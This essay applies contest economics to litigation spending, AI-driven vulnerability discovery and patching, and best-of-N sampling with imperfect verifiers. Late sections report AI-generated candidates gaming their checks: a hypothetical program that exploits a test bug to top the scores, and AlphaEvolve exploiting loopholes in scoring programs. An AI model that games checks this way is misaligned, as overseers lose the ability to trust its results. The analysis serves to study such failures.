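Unlike a trader, who competes with a whole market, a litigant only has to beat one known opponent. Suppose a builder sues a supplier for $1 million over faulty steel, and the only question is whether the supplier is liable. Raising the builder's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $10,000 to the builder and costs the supplier the same amount. In a $1 billion case, that percentage point would be worth $10 million. The value of better legal work depends on how good the other side's work is and how much money is in dispute.

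### Merits, money and luck

In *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, Katz (1988) models a trial in which each side pays for research that produces arguments. The plaintiff, who brings the suit, makes P arguments and the defendant makes D. The merits of the case, M, act as a head start, which is negative if the facts and the law favor the defendant. The plaintiff wins if

P + M > D + S·u,

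where u is luck, such as the judge's background or the jury's biases, and S sets how much luck matters. The plaintiff's chance of winning then follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as in a tournament between workers, so an extra argument is worth most in an even case.

Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2015), in *Rent-Seeking and Litigation*, build on a 1999 model by Farmer and Pecorino that treats the merits as a multiplier. If the plaintiff spends X and the defendant spends Y, the plaintiff wins with probability

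μXʳ / (μXʳ + Yʳ).

The merits favor the plaintiff when μ is above 1, and a higher r makes spending matter more. The formula is the general Tullock contest when μ is 1. Katz's model gives the same formula, with μ equal to e^M, if arguments grow with the logarithm of spending and luck follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve.

If both sides pay their own costs and neither gives up, each spends rμV/(1 + μ)² on a dispute worth V. The table applies this formula to a $1 million case with r = 1.

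| Plaintiff's chance if both spend the same | Spending by each side | Plaintiff's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| 20% | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 80% | $160,000 | $640,000 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $810,000 |

Close cases draw the most spending, as in Katz's model. When r is above 1, a side with a weak enough case is better off giving up. At r = 1.5, for example, a plaintiff is better off not suing if their chance of winning would be less than one in three when both sides spend the same amount.

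The payoff from spending is convex only when r is above 1 and the side's chance of winning is below (r − 1)/(2r). This threshold is 17 percent at r = 1.5 and 25 percent at r = 2. Katz likewise notes that an underdog may face increasing returns over some range of spending. The payoff is steep but concave when opponents are evenly matched.

In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) treat a result as just if the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's share of the fault. They find that whether the result is just depends on how decisive effort is relative to the truth. Suppose the defendant is 70 percent at fault and the plaintiff would have a 70 percent chance of winning if both sides spent equally, but the plaintiff can afford only half of what the defendant spends. By the formula above, the plaintiff's chance falls to 62 percent at r = 0.5 and to 54 percent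 at r = 1.

Money can decide a case even if the court always rules for the better argument. *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2000) gives the example of two equally suitable parents fighting for custody. The court can only compare the cases their lawyers present. If more spending always produces a better case, the parent who spends more wins.

### When the loser pays

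Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers. Under the English rule, the loser pays for both sides. Katz (1998) explains in the survey *Indemnity of Legal Fees* why the English rule leads to more spending per case. It adds the legal bills to the amount at stake, and it makes each extra dollar cost less on average because the other side may have to pay it. A plaintiff with a 90 percent chance of winning expects to bear only 10 cents of each extra dollar it spends, while the defendant expects to bear 90 cents of each of its own, so the rule strengthens whichever side is already ahead.

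In the multiplier model, two evenly matched sides each spend rV/4 under the American rule and rV/(2(1 − r)) under a pure English rule. In a $1 million case, each side would spend the following amounts:

| How much spending matters (r) | Each side's spending, American rule | Each side's spending, English rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $25,000 | $56,000 |
| 0.2 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.5 | $125,000 | $500,000 |

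Under the English rule, the plaintiff in the last row has an even chance of gaining $1 million or paying $1 million in legal bills, so its expected gain is zero. As r approaches 1, spending under that rule grows without limit. Real courts prevent this by making the loser pay only the costs the court considers reasonable.

High costs also discourage people from going to court. Baye and colleagues conclude that the American rule leads to less spending per trial but more trials. Carbonara and colleagues find that an English rule with a cap on what the loser pays can reduce the number of lawsuits and possibly spending.

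The limited evidence mostly supports these predictions. Katz's survey reports a simulation, based partly on data from American lawsuits, in which switching to the English rule raised spending per case by about 125 percent. Florida used the rule for medical malpractice from 1980 to 1985. Patients dropped more claims early, and defendants spent more on each case. Total spending rose even though fewer cases went to court. The average judgment also rose, from $25,190 to $69,390, probably because patients with weak or small claims had dropped them.

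England tested a change in the other direction when one of its intellectual property courts limited how much the loser has to pay. Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fee Shifting On Litigation*, found that more patent cases followed and that larger plaintiffs spent less on them. Smaller plaintiffs settled more often and won less often.

### What a better lawyer is worth

People who sued in US federal courts without a lawyer lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the *ABA Journal*'s *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Having a lawyer helps less than that figure suggests, because lawyers turn down many weak cases, especially when they get paid only if they win.

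A randomized experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets help. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, cite a 2013 experiment by Greiner and colleagues as evidence that legal assistance materially improves results. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, cites the same work to support the claim that superficial help doesn't reliably do so. But neither point establishes how much an excellent lawyer adds over a good one, which is what matters in a dispute between two large companies.

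High pay at leading law firms can't settle this either, because those firms also attract the largest cases. As with chief executives, the clients with the most at stake outbid others for the best lawyers, so lawyers' pay can rise increasingly steeply with skill even when each client gets diminishing returns from legal spending.

Most legal work has much lower stakes. A simple will needs no more work once it is valid, and someone who buys a defective pen won't sue over it. Even in large cases, courts limit how much lawyers can say. The main brief in a US federal appeal normally can't exceed 13,000 words, so once a brief reaches that limit, a better lawyer or AI can help only by choosing better arguments.

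Most lawsuits end in a settlement, but better legal work can still pay because the expected result at trial affects what each side will accept. In the even $1 million case with r at 1, the plaintiff should accept anything above $250,000, and the defendant should pay up to $750,000. If only the plaintiff has the AI from the earlier contest example, which cuts the cost of effort to a tenth, those limits rise to $826,000 and $992,000, so the plaintiff gets a larger settlement.

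### More lawsuits and longer ones

For two decades, about 11 percent of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved people without lawyers. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from about 23,000 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 as of May. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed, so most of the new cases seem to be additional disputes.

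Several findings suggest that AI is part of the reason. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and was nearly absent in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, including some written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023 and 18 percent of those filed in early 2026.

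Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was also rising, that federal agencies cut back on enforcement in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves, and that AI detectors are unreliable. The enforcement cuts can't explain why the share had already reached 14.5 percent in 2024. Debt is a more plausible cause, but Cohen-Sasson found that the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived for financial hardship fell from 42 to 36 percent. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the increase, though neither study can determine how much.

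AI seems to help people file lawsuits more than it helps them win. Cohen-Sasson used writing style to identify complaints that looked AI-written and compared them with others from the same period. The AI-style complaints had more legal citations (6.0 per 1,000 words versus 4.4), but judges dismissed more of these complaints (61 percent versus 54 percent). People who use AI may have weaker cases, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made their cases worse.

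Some extra citations do harm. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

Results for people without lawyers have changed little overall. Shah and Levy found that fewer than 1 percent of cases that ended within 180 days were clear wins, both before and after AI. But because there were more cases, settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, so more people may be getting something.

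Each case also makes more work for the court. By mid-2025, an average case involving someone without a lawyer produced 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. The contest models predict this increase when arguments become easier for everyone to produce, though document counts can't show whether the parties now spend less on a dispute. One side can also use easily produced text to burden the other, for instance by sending a long list of questions and document requests that takes weeks to answer.

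Federal courts can't easily expand to keep up, because only Congress can add judgeships. According to Shah and Levy, federal judges may not use AI to draft opinions, and most district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used it in a filing. If overloaded judges make less predictable decisions, luck will matter more. In Katz's model, more luck reduces spending in close cases, where an extra argument becomes less likely to decide the result, and increases spending in one-sided cases. Luck also tends to help underdogs, which could encourage still more people with weak cases to sue.

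### When it helps to be known for not stopping

Katz shows that a litigant can sometimes gain by committing to a level of spending before the opponent decides how much to spend. The opponent spends less in response to extra spending by the favorite, but more in response to extra spending by the underdog.

In the earlier table, one plaintiff has an 80 percent chance of winning at equal spending. Normally both sides spend $160,000, and the plaintiff expects to gain $640,000. If the plaintiff can commit in advance to spending $250,000, the defendant's best response is to spend nothing, and the plaintiff gains $750,000. A plaintiff with a 20 percent chance does better by committing to spend less than usual. If it commits to $62,500, the defendant cuts its spending from $160,000 to about $109,000, and the plaintiff's expected gain rises from $40,000 to $62,500.

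A favorite may therefore want an AI agent that will keep working, and an underdog may want one that will stop early, provided the opponent knows this. Katz considers a commitment to overspend more believable than a commitment to hold back, because a litigant can't take back money already spent but can easily break a promise. An agent with a spending limit that the opponent could verify would make restraint more believable too. Even the favorite has no reason to commit more than $250,000, since the defendant has already given up at that point.

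## Software security: the value of the next vulnerability

A company that sells software has to defend it against anyone who might attack it, for as long as people use it, whereas a litigant faces one known opponent. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a program's security, for instance to read private files. Because an attacker may need only one usable flaw, the company would like to remove them all.

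### Why the last flaw can matter more than the first

Suppose a break-in would cost a company $10 million, and attackers find each remaining flaw with probability p, independently of the others. With k flaws left, the program stays safe with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows how much fixing one more flaw is worth.

| Flaws left before the fix | Value of the fix if p is 5% | Value of the fix if p is 50% |
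|---|---|---|
| 10 | $315,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $407,000 | $313,000 |
| 3 | $451,000 | $1.25 million |
| 2 | $475,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 | $500,000 | $5 million |

Against strong attackers, fixing the first of ten flaws achieves almost nothing, because they will probably find one of the other nine. Fixing the last one is worth about 500 times as much. The defender's payoff is therefore convex in the number of flaws fixed, like the payoff from a long chain of tasks that must all succeed. Against weak attackers, it is nearly linear. The attacker's payoff is concave, because the first usable flaw earns most of the money and a second is mainly a backup.

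The asymmetry shrinks or reverses when an attack needs several flaws in sequence, as attacks on modern phones often do. The defender can then stop the attack by fixing any one of those flaws.

### What more machines find

The effort needed to find the last flaw depends on how quickly the search slows down. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this slowdown for fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and record which ones make it crash. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated the effect of adding machines by counting an hour on one machine as half an hour on two. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so the results are optimistic.

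In a set of 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines would find in under a minute the same flaws that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes to find. But within a fixed time, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new flaws, so the number of machines needed to find each additional flaw grew exponentially.

The explanation is that some flaws are far rarer than others. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

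S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Doubling the number of inputs a fuzzer tries doubles its chance of finding any single flaw, until finding it is nearly certain. Suppose one input in a million triggers the easiest flaw, one in two million the next, one in four million the one after that, and so on. Doubling the inputs then makes each flaw as easy to find as the next easier one was before, so the fuzzer finds about one more. If all flaws were equally rare, a fuzzer with enough machines would instead find most of them at about the same time.

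In one of Böhme and Falk's examples, Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines. It then runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical flaws and fixes them. After that, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most another five. Böhme and Falk give an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, a chance of about 15 percent or less of finding one. That looks too low, because five flaws for a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 flaws per doubling, which implies roughly even odds.

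These costs can cancel the convexity in the earlier table. If attackers have a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw, every fix doubles the chance that the program stays safe. If each further flaw also takes twice as many machines to find, the chance of staying safe rises linearly with spending. The payoff is convex only if attackers have a better than 50 percent chance of finding each flaw, and concave if their chance is lower. Since flaws that are hard for the defender to find are usually hard for attackers too, the last few fixes probably have a concave payoff in most programs.

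A better tool can make rarely found flaws easy to find. Böhme and Falk conclude that companies should build smarter fuzzers instead of buying more machines, much as drug companies gain more from an accurate test than from a larger library of compounds. Security researchers who commented on their results thought that better tools could cut the cost of finding flaws by orders of magnitude.

### Why some flaws get cheaper while others get dearer

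Brokers buy and resell exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw. The most a broker would pay rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, according to Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. The top price is now $7 million to $9 million, for a chain of flaws that takes over a modern smartphone without the owner clicking anything. Exploits for the Chrome and Safari browsers sell for $3 million. Over the same decade, flaws that an automated tool can easily find lost most of their value.

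Both trends make sense if buyers pay for exclusivity. Suppose a flaw earns its owner $100,000 a month until somebody else discovers it and the developer fixes it. If there is a 50 percent chance of that each month, the flaw lasts two months on average and is worth $200,000. At 1 percent, it lasts 100 months and is worth $10 million. Better tools might raise the 50 percent chance to 90 percent, which would cut that flaw's value to about $111,000, but leave the 1 percent chance unchanged. Once the easier flaws are gone, buyers have fewer alternatives and may bid more for those that remain.

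Vlcek concludes that AI isn't turning the discovery of flaws into a commodity. His company, AISLE, sells an AI tool for finding them, so it benefits if customers believe this. The prices are also weaker evidence than he suggests, because they are top offers for the hardest targets. They may have risen because phones have become harder to break into or because more buyers have entered the market. They would also rise if usable flaws were running out, which is nearly the opposite of his conclusion.

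A flaw can also do great damage without being hard to find. Vlcek's own example is MOVEit, a file-transfer program in which an ordinary type of flaw led to break-ins at thousands of organizations and billions of dollars in losses. For a defender, the value of finding a flaw depends on where it is and how many people use the software, and a broker's price for a phone exploit doesn't measure either.

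### What AI added in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model and treated finding flaws and writing exploits as separate skills.

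The review found a clear jump in the ability to write exploits. On an index built from about fifteen tests, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in discovery is harder to judge. Publicly disclosed serious flaws at 21 major organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public test of discovery still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

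Results varied widely between projects. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic doesn't report how much effort went into each search, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a longer search.

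Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgment about which ones are serious. Its skill with exploits helps because a working exploit proves a flaw is real. Results still vary with the setting. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws with the new models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. It also says that about 30 percent of the models' reports were false.

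### The people who check and fix

Somebody has to confirm each flaw, report it and write a patch, and these steps now take longer than finding it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table shows how far the flaws that the model rated as serious had progressed through these steps by May 22, 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
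| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to developers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some developers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to fix them. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since developers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

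Few fixes had followed by November, at least in Anthropic's public records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that between September 8 and November 2, total findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while those listed as fixed rose from 202 to 217. The count of fixes is too low. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and some developers patch flaws without announcing it. But even if ten times as many had been fixed, most of the findings would remain unfixed. Many reports were also wrong or unimportant. Of 34 published reports about curl, its developers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

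Companies that fix their own code move faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic security tool used a model already on general sale to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Fewer false alarms help an overloaded developer, but only up to a point. Suppose checking a report takes one hour and fixing a real flaw takes four. If 5 percent of reports are real, each fix takes 24 hours of work, including the time spent on false alarms. At 50 percent it takes 6 hours, and at 90 percent about 5. Going from 5 to 50 percent quadruples the number of fixes a developer can make in the same time, while going from 50 to 90 adds only 17 percent, because at 50 percent fixing flaws already takes up most of the time.

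For a team with a long backlog of unfixed flaws, finding another is worthwhile only if it is more serious than those. Such a team should pay for an agent that picks out the dangerous flaws or writes reliable patches, and it gains little from one that never stops searching.

### Whether the supply runs out

If defenders could find nearly every flaw first, attackers would have almost nothing left to exploit. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender and the attackers each independently find the same share of them. The table shows how many flaws the attackers have found that the defender hasn't fixed.

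| Share found by each side | If the defender fixes all it finds | If the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 19 | 22 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use almost every flaw they find. As AI improves, the defender's position at first gets worse and later gets much better, but only if patches keep up with the flaws found. In practice the two sides don't search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and which side benefits will depend on how quickly defenders patch them.

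Anthropic expects a similar course, with a dangerous period while people find flaws faster than they fix them, followed by much safer software as developers catch flaws before release.

Vlcek thinks defenders will never catch up, because each better tool exposes flaws that no earlier tool could find. He cites OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library in which people still find new flaws after years of automated testing. He concedes that the number of flaws is finite. Developers also keep adding code, so some of the newly found flaws may be recent rather than old ones that earlier tools missed.

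In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) goes further and argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of flaw. But a method can fail on some programs and still work on the one a company cares about, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular program has endless flaws. Spring's advice to patch quickly and build systems that can survive an attack is sound while the question stays open. In the table above, fast patching matters more than which view of the supply is right.

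Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain by checking how often separate searches find the same ones, much as ecologists estimate fish populations by tagging and recapturing fish. If two tools each find 100 flaws in a program and 10 are the same, the program has about 1,000 flaws; if 80 are the same, it has about 125. Vlcek reports that different tools' findings barely overlap, which suggests that many flaws remain. But duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, so other people are finding many of the same flaws. Duplicates are still only about 4 percent of all the findings, and nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can examine most of those findings. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this secrecy in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*.

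### Proof as a ceiling

Unlike a search that finds nothing, a mathematical proof can show that no flaws of the kind it covers remain. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Proving the security of one operating system core, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI can now write the proofs, and Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that its mistakes do little harm because a small, trusted proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

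In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In the process, Claude found flaws that had gone undetected for years. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the proofs run to a billion lines, so people have to rely on the proof checker.

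Proving that a program has no more flaws of a certain kind limits what further searching can earn. Suppose the first flaw costs $1,000 to find and each later one costs twice as much as the one before. The tenth then costs $512,000, and the company still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh. A proof that costs $300,000 is cheaper than finding the tenth flaw and rules out any more of the same kind, so neither the company nor an attacker gains anything by looking for them. The agent can stop once the proof checker accepts its proof, as it can with a mathematical conjecture.

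The October proofs cover only 239 test programs that use the libraries, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that these programs won't crash, misuse memory or fail their built-in checks. They don't cover applications that use the libraries in other ways.

The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. Other researchers have begun to work on proofs for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything one x86 Linux program does.

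Some flaws remain even if the proof and the model of the machine are both perfect. A hospital's software could run without crashing and still show a patient's records to anyone who asks, because nobody specified who may see them. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company sells verification services, but the hospital example supports their argument. The checker can confirm that the software meets its specification, but only someone who knows how the hospital works can tell whether the specification is right.

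## Generating many candidates and keeping the best

A company that needs a proof, a faster program or a new molecule could run a model 1,000 times, end each run after an hour and keep the result that a verifier scores highest. This is an alternative to having one agent work until it finds an outstanding result. The best of 1,000 results can be far better than a typical one, especially when the distribution of quality has a heavy tail. Each run makes one limited attempt, and the verifier only scores what it receives. If this works well enough, buyers could get the extreme results that convex payoffs reward without any component that pursues an open-ended goal.

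### How many candidates to pay for

*An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) developed the model behind the earlier result that cheaper tests raise total spending only where the tail is heavy. A company tests n product designs at a cost of c each and sells the most profitable one. If the tail is light, the expected profit from the best design is b·ln n plus a constant, where b measures how much the designs vary. One more test adds about b/n, so the company should stop when b/n falls to c, which happens after b/c tests.

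For a heavy tail of exponent α, with b again setting the scale, de Treville and colleagues give the best number of tests as

n = [(b/(cα)) · Γ((α − 1)/α)]^(α/(α − 1)).

The table shows what happens at b = $10,000 when the cost of a test falls from $1,000 to $100.

| Tail | Tests at $1,000 each | Total spending | Tests at $100 each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | $10,000 | 100 | $10,000 |
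| Heavy, α = 3 | 10 | $9,600 | 303 | $30,300 |
| Heavy, α = 2 | 79 | $78,500 | 7,854 | $785,400 |

With a heavy tail, the company spends 1/α of the best design's expected profit on tests, which is a third when α = 3 and half when α = 2.

The formulas assume that a test reveals exactly how profitable a design would be and that a company can run as many tests as it can pay for. The second assumption did not hold for the venture capital firm that de Treville and colleagues studied. Over 11 years it received 3,631 proposals, evaluated about 700 and invested in 35. It turned away another 66 that looked interesting because the staff had no time to evaluate them. With a tail exponent of 2.5, which the researchers estimated from newly listed companies, evaluating those 66 would have raised the portfolio's expected value by about 3.5 percent, or about $5 million on an average portfolio of $151 million.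 That is more than enough to pay for the extra staff. A company that generates candidates with AI can easily end up in the same position, with more promising candidates than its staff can check.

### What an imperfect verifier does to the odds

AI researchers call this method best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. Coverage is the chance that at least one candidate is correct. If each candidate is correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1 percent, 100 candidates give 63 percent coverage and 500 give 99 percent.

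Coverage grows more slowly when some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, older model that solves problems from the MATH test 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96 percent coverage. Actual coverage is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

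Coverage also counts a correct candidate that the verifier fails to pick. Suppose the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. Let a be the chance that a try is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The system has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whatever it submits is correct with probability a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Its chance of success is therefore

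(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches a/s. Suppose 1 percent of tries are correct and the verifier accepts 90 percent of those, so a is 0.009. If it also accepts 1 percent of wrong tries, s is 0.009 + 0.0099 = 0.0189, and success can't exceed about 48 percent.

| Wrong tries accepted | Success with 10 tries | With 100 tries | With 1,000 tries | Ceiling |
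|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 60% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 8.6% | 57% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 41% | 48% | 48% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

A verifier that accepts 1 percent of wrong candidates is almost as good as a perfect one when the company makes ten tries, but it makes the company lose half its successes at 1,000 tries.

The rarer a correct candidate is, the more accurate the verifier has to be. If only one candidate in a million is correct and the verifier accepts 0.1 percent of the wrong ones, less than 0.1 percent of the accepted candidates will be correct. For 90 percent to be correct, the verifier could accept no more than about one wrong candidate in ten million. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because convex payoffs often reward very rare results.

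A system without a verifier can take a majority vote, submitting the answer that most tries agree on. On MATH, Iyengar found that coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98 percent while majority voting stayed near 43 percent. Majority voting can select only common answers, and on a hard problem the correct answer may appear once in a thousand tries.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, the system can also satisfice by stopping at the first accepted candidate, since later ones are no more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping there gave about the same success rate and saved 5 to 25 percent of the budget.

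### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28 percent of the solutions wrong when the problem had needed two attempts to get an accepted solution, and 49 percent wrong when it had needed five to eight. Some of the solutions judged wrong may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The formula explains the increase, because correct solutions are probably rare for problems that take many attempts.

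Asking more verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The system's success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

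A verifier can also pass a larger share of wrong candidates when the company upgrades the model that produces them. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to identify the correct programs. The basic tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those by the much stronger GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. The company therefore has to remeasure the verifier's error rate after each upgrade.

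Strict checking can lower the success rate when there are few candidates. In tests on real software problems, an agent given one attempt succeeded 32.5 percent of the time. Submitting the attempt only if an AI verifier gave it at least a 50 percent chance of being right lowered that to 25.1 percent, because the verifier rejected some good solutions and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's method for planning such searches therefore skipped the verifier with one attempt, used a lenient threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more. But with two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring one did better than using any of the thresholds.

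### When more candidates make the choice worse

Extra candidates can make the result worse when the system submits the one with the highest score, whereas in the accept-or-reject formula they either help or make no difference. Suppose 10 percent of programs are correct and score 90, most wrong ones score 50, and one in 10,000 exploits a bug in the test to score 100 without doing the job. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one of them exploits the bug and is submitted instead of a correct program.

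| Programs generated | Chance that the top scorer is correct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% |

The test is excellent for choosing among 100 programs and useless for choosing among 100,000.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that the same can happen without a bug, if wrong answers have more variable scores than correct ones. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. With many candidates, the highest score in each group is roughly its mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Correct answers start ahead if μc is higher, but the best wrong score rises faster if σw is larger. The two are equal when

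μc + σc·√(2 ln n) = μw + σw·√(2 ln n),

which gives the turning point

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point comes at about 7 candidates. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 at about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change the turning point enormously. The formula also ignores how rare correct answers are, so it gives only a rough scale for when extra candidates become harmful.

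Yano and colleagues checked the idea on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. They scored the answers with six reward models, which are AI models that rate answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which makes a wrong answer more likely to get the top score when there are many candidates.

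They also tested a rule for stopping early. After generating at least 32 answers, the system fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes the one with the higher average represents the correct answers, and stops if it has passed the estimated turning point. On problems where extra answers did harm, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N and generated fewer answers. On other problems, it didn't improve accuracy. These results come from the reward model for which such harm was especially common, and the rule can fail if wrong answers score higher on average.

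### Systems that already search this way

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, a second program runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a way to assign jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

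In all these cases, a program could score a candidate quickly, but these scores can still have loopholes. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025 and found that it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring. For instance, a scoring program might check only certain points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. People then had to write a stricter check.

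Most work has no such scoring program. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) tried to build a good verifier out of many weak ones. Their system, Weaver, estimates how accurate each AI verifier is, mostly from how often it agrees with the others, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. When Weaver chose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 87.7 percent on reasoning and mathematics tests, compared with 86.7 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model specially trained in reasoning. The team then trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores. This model kept nearly all of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97 percent.

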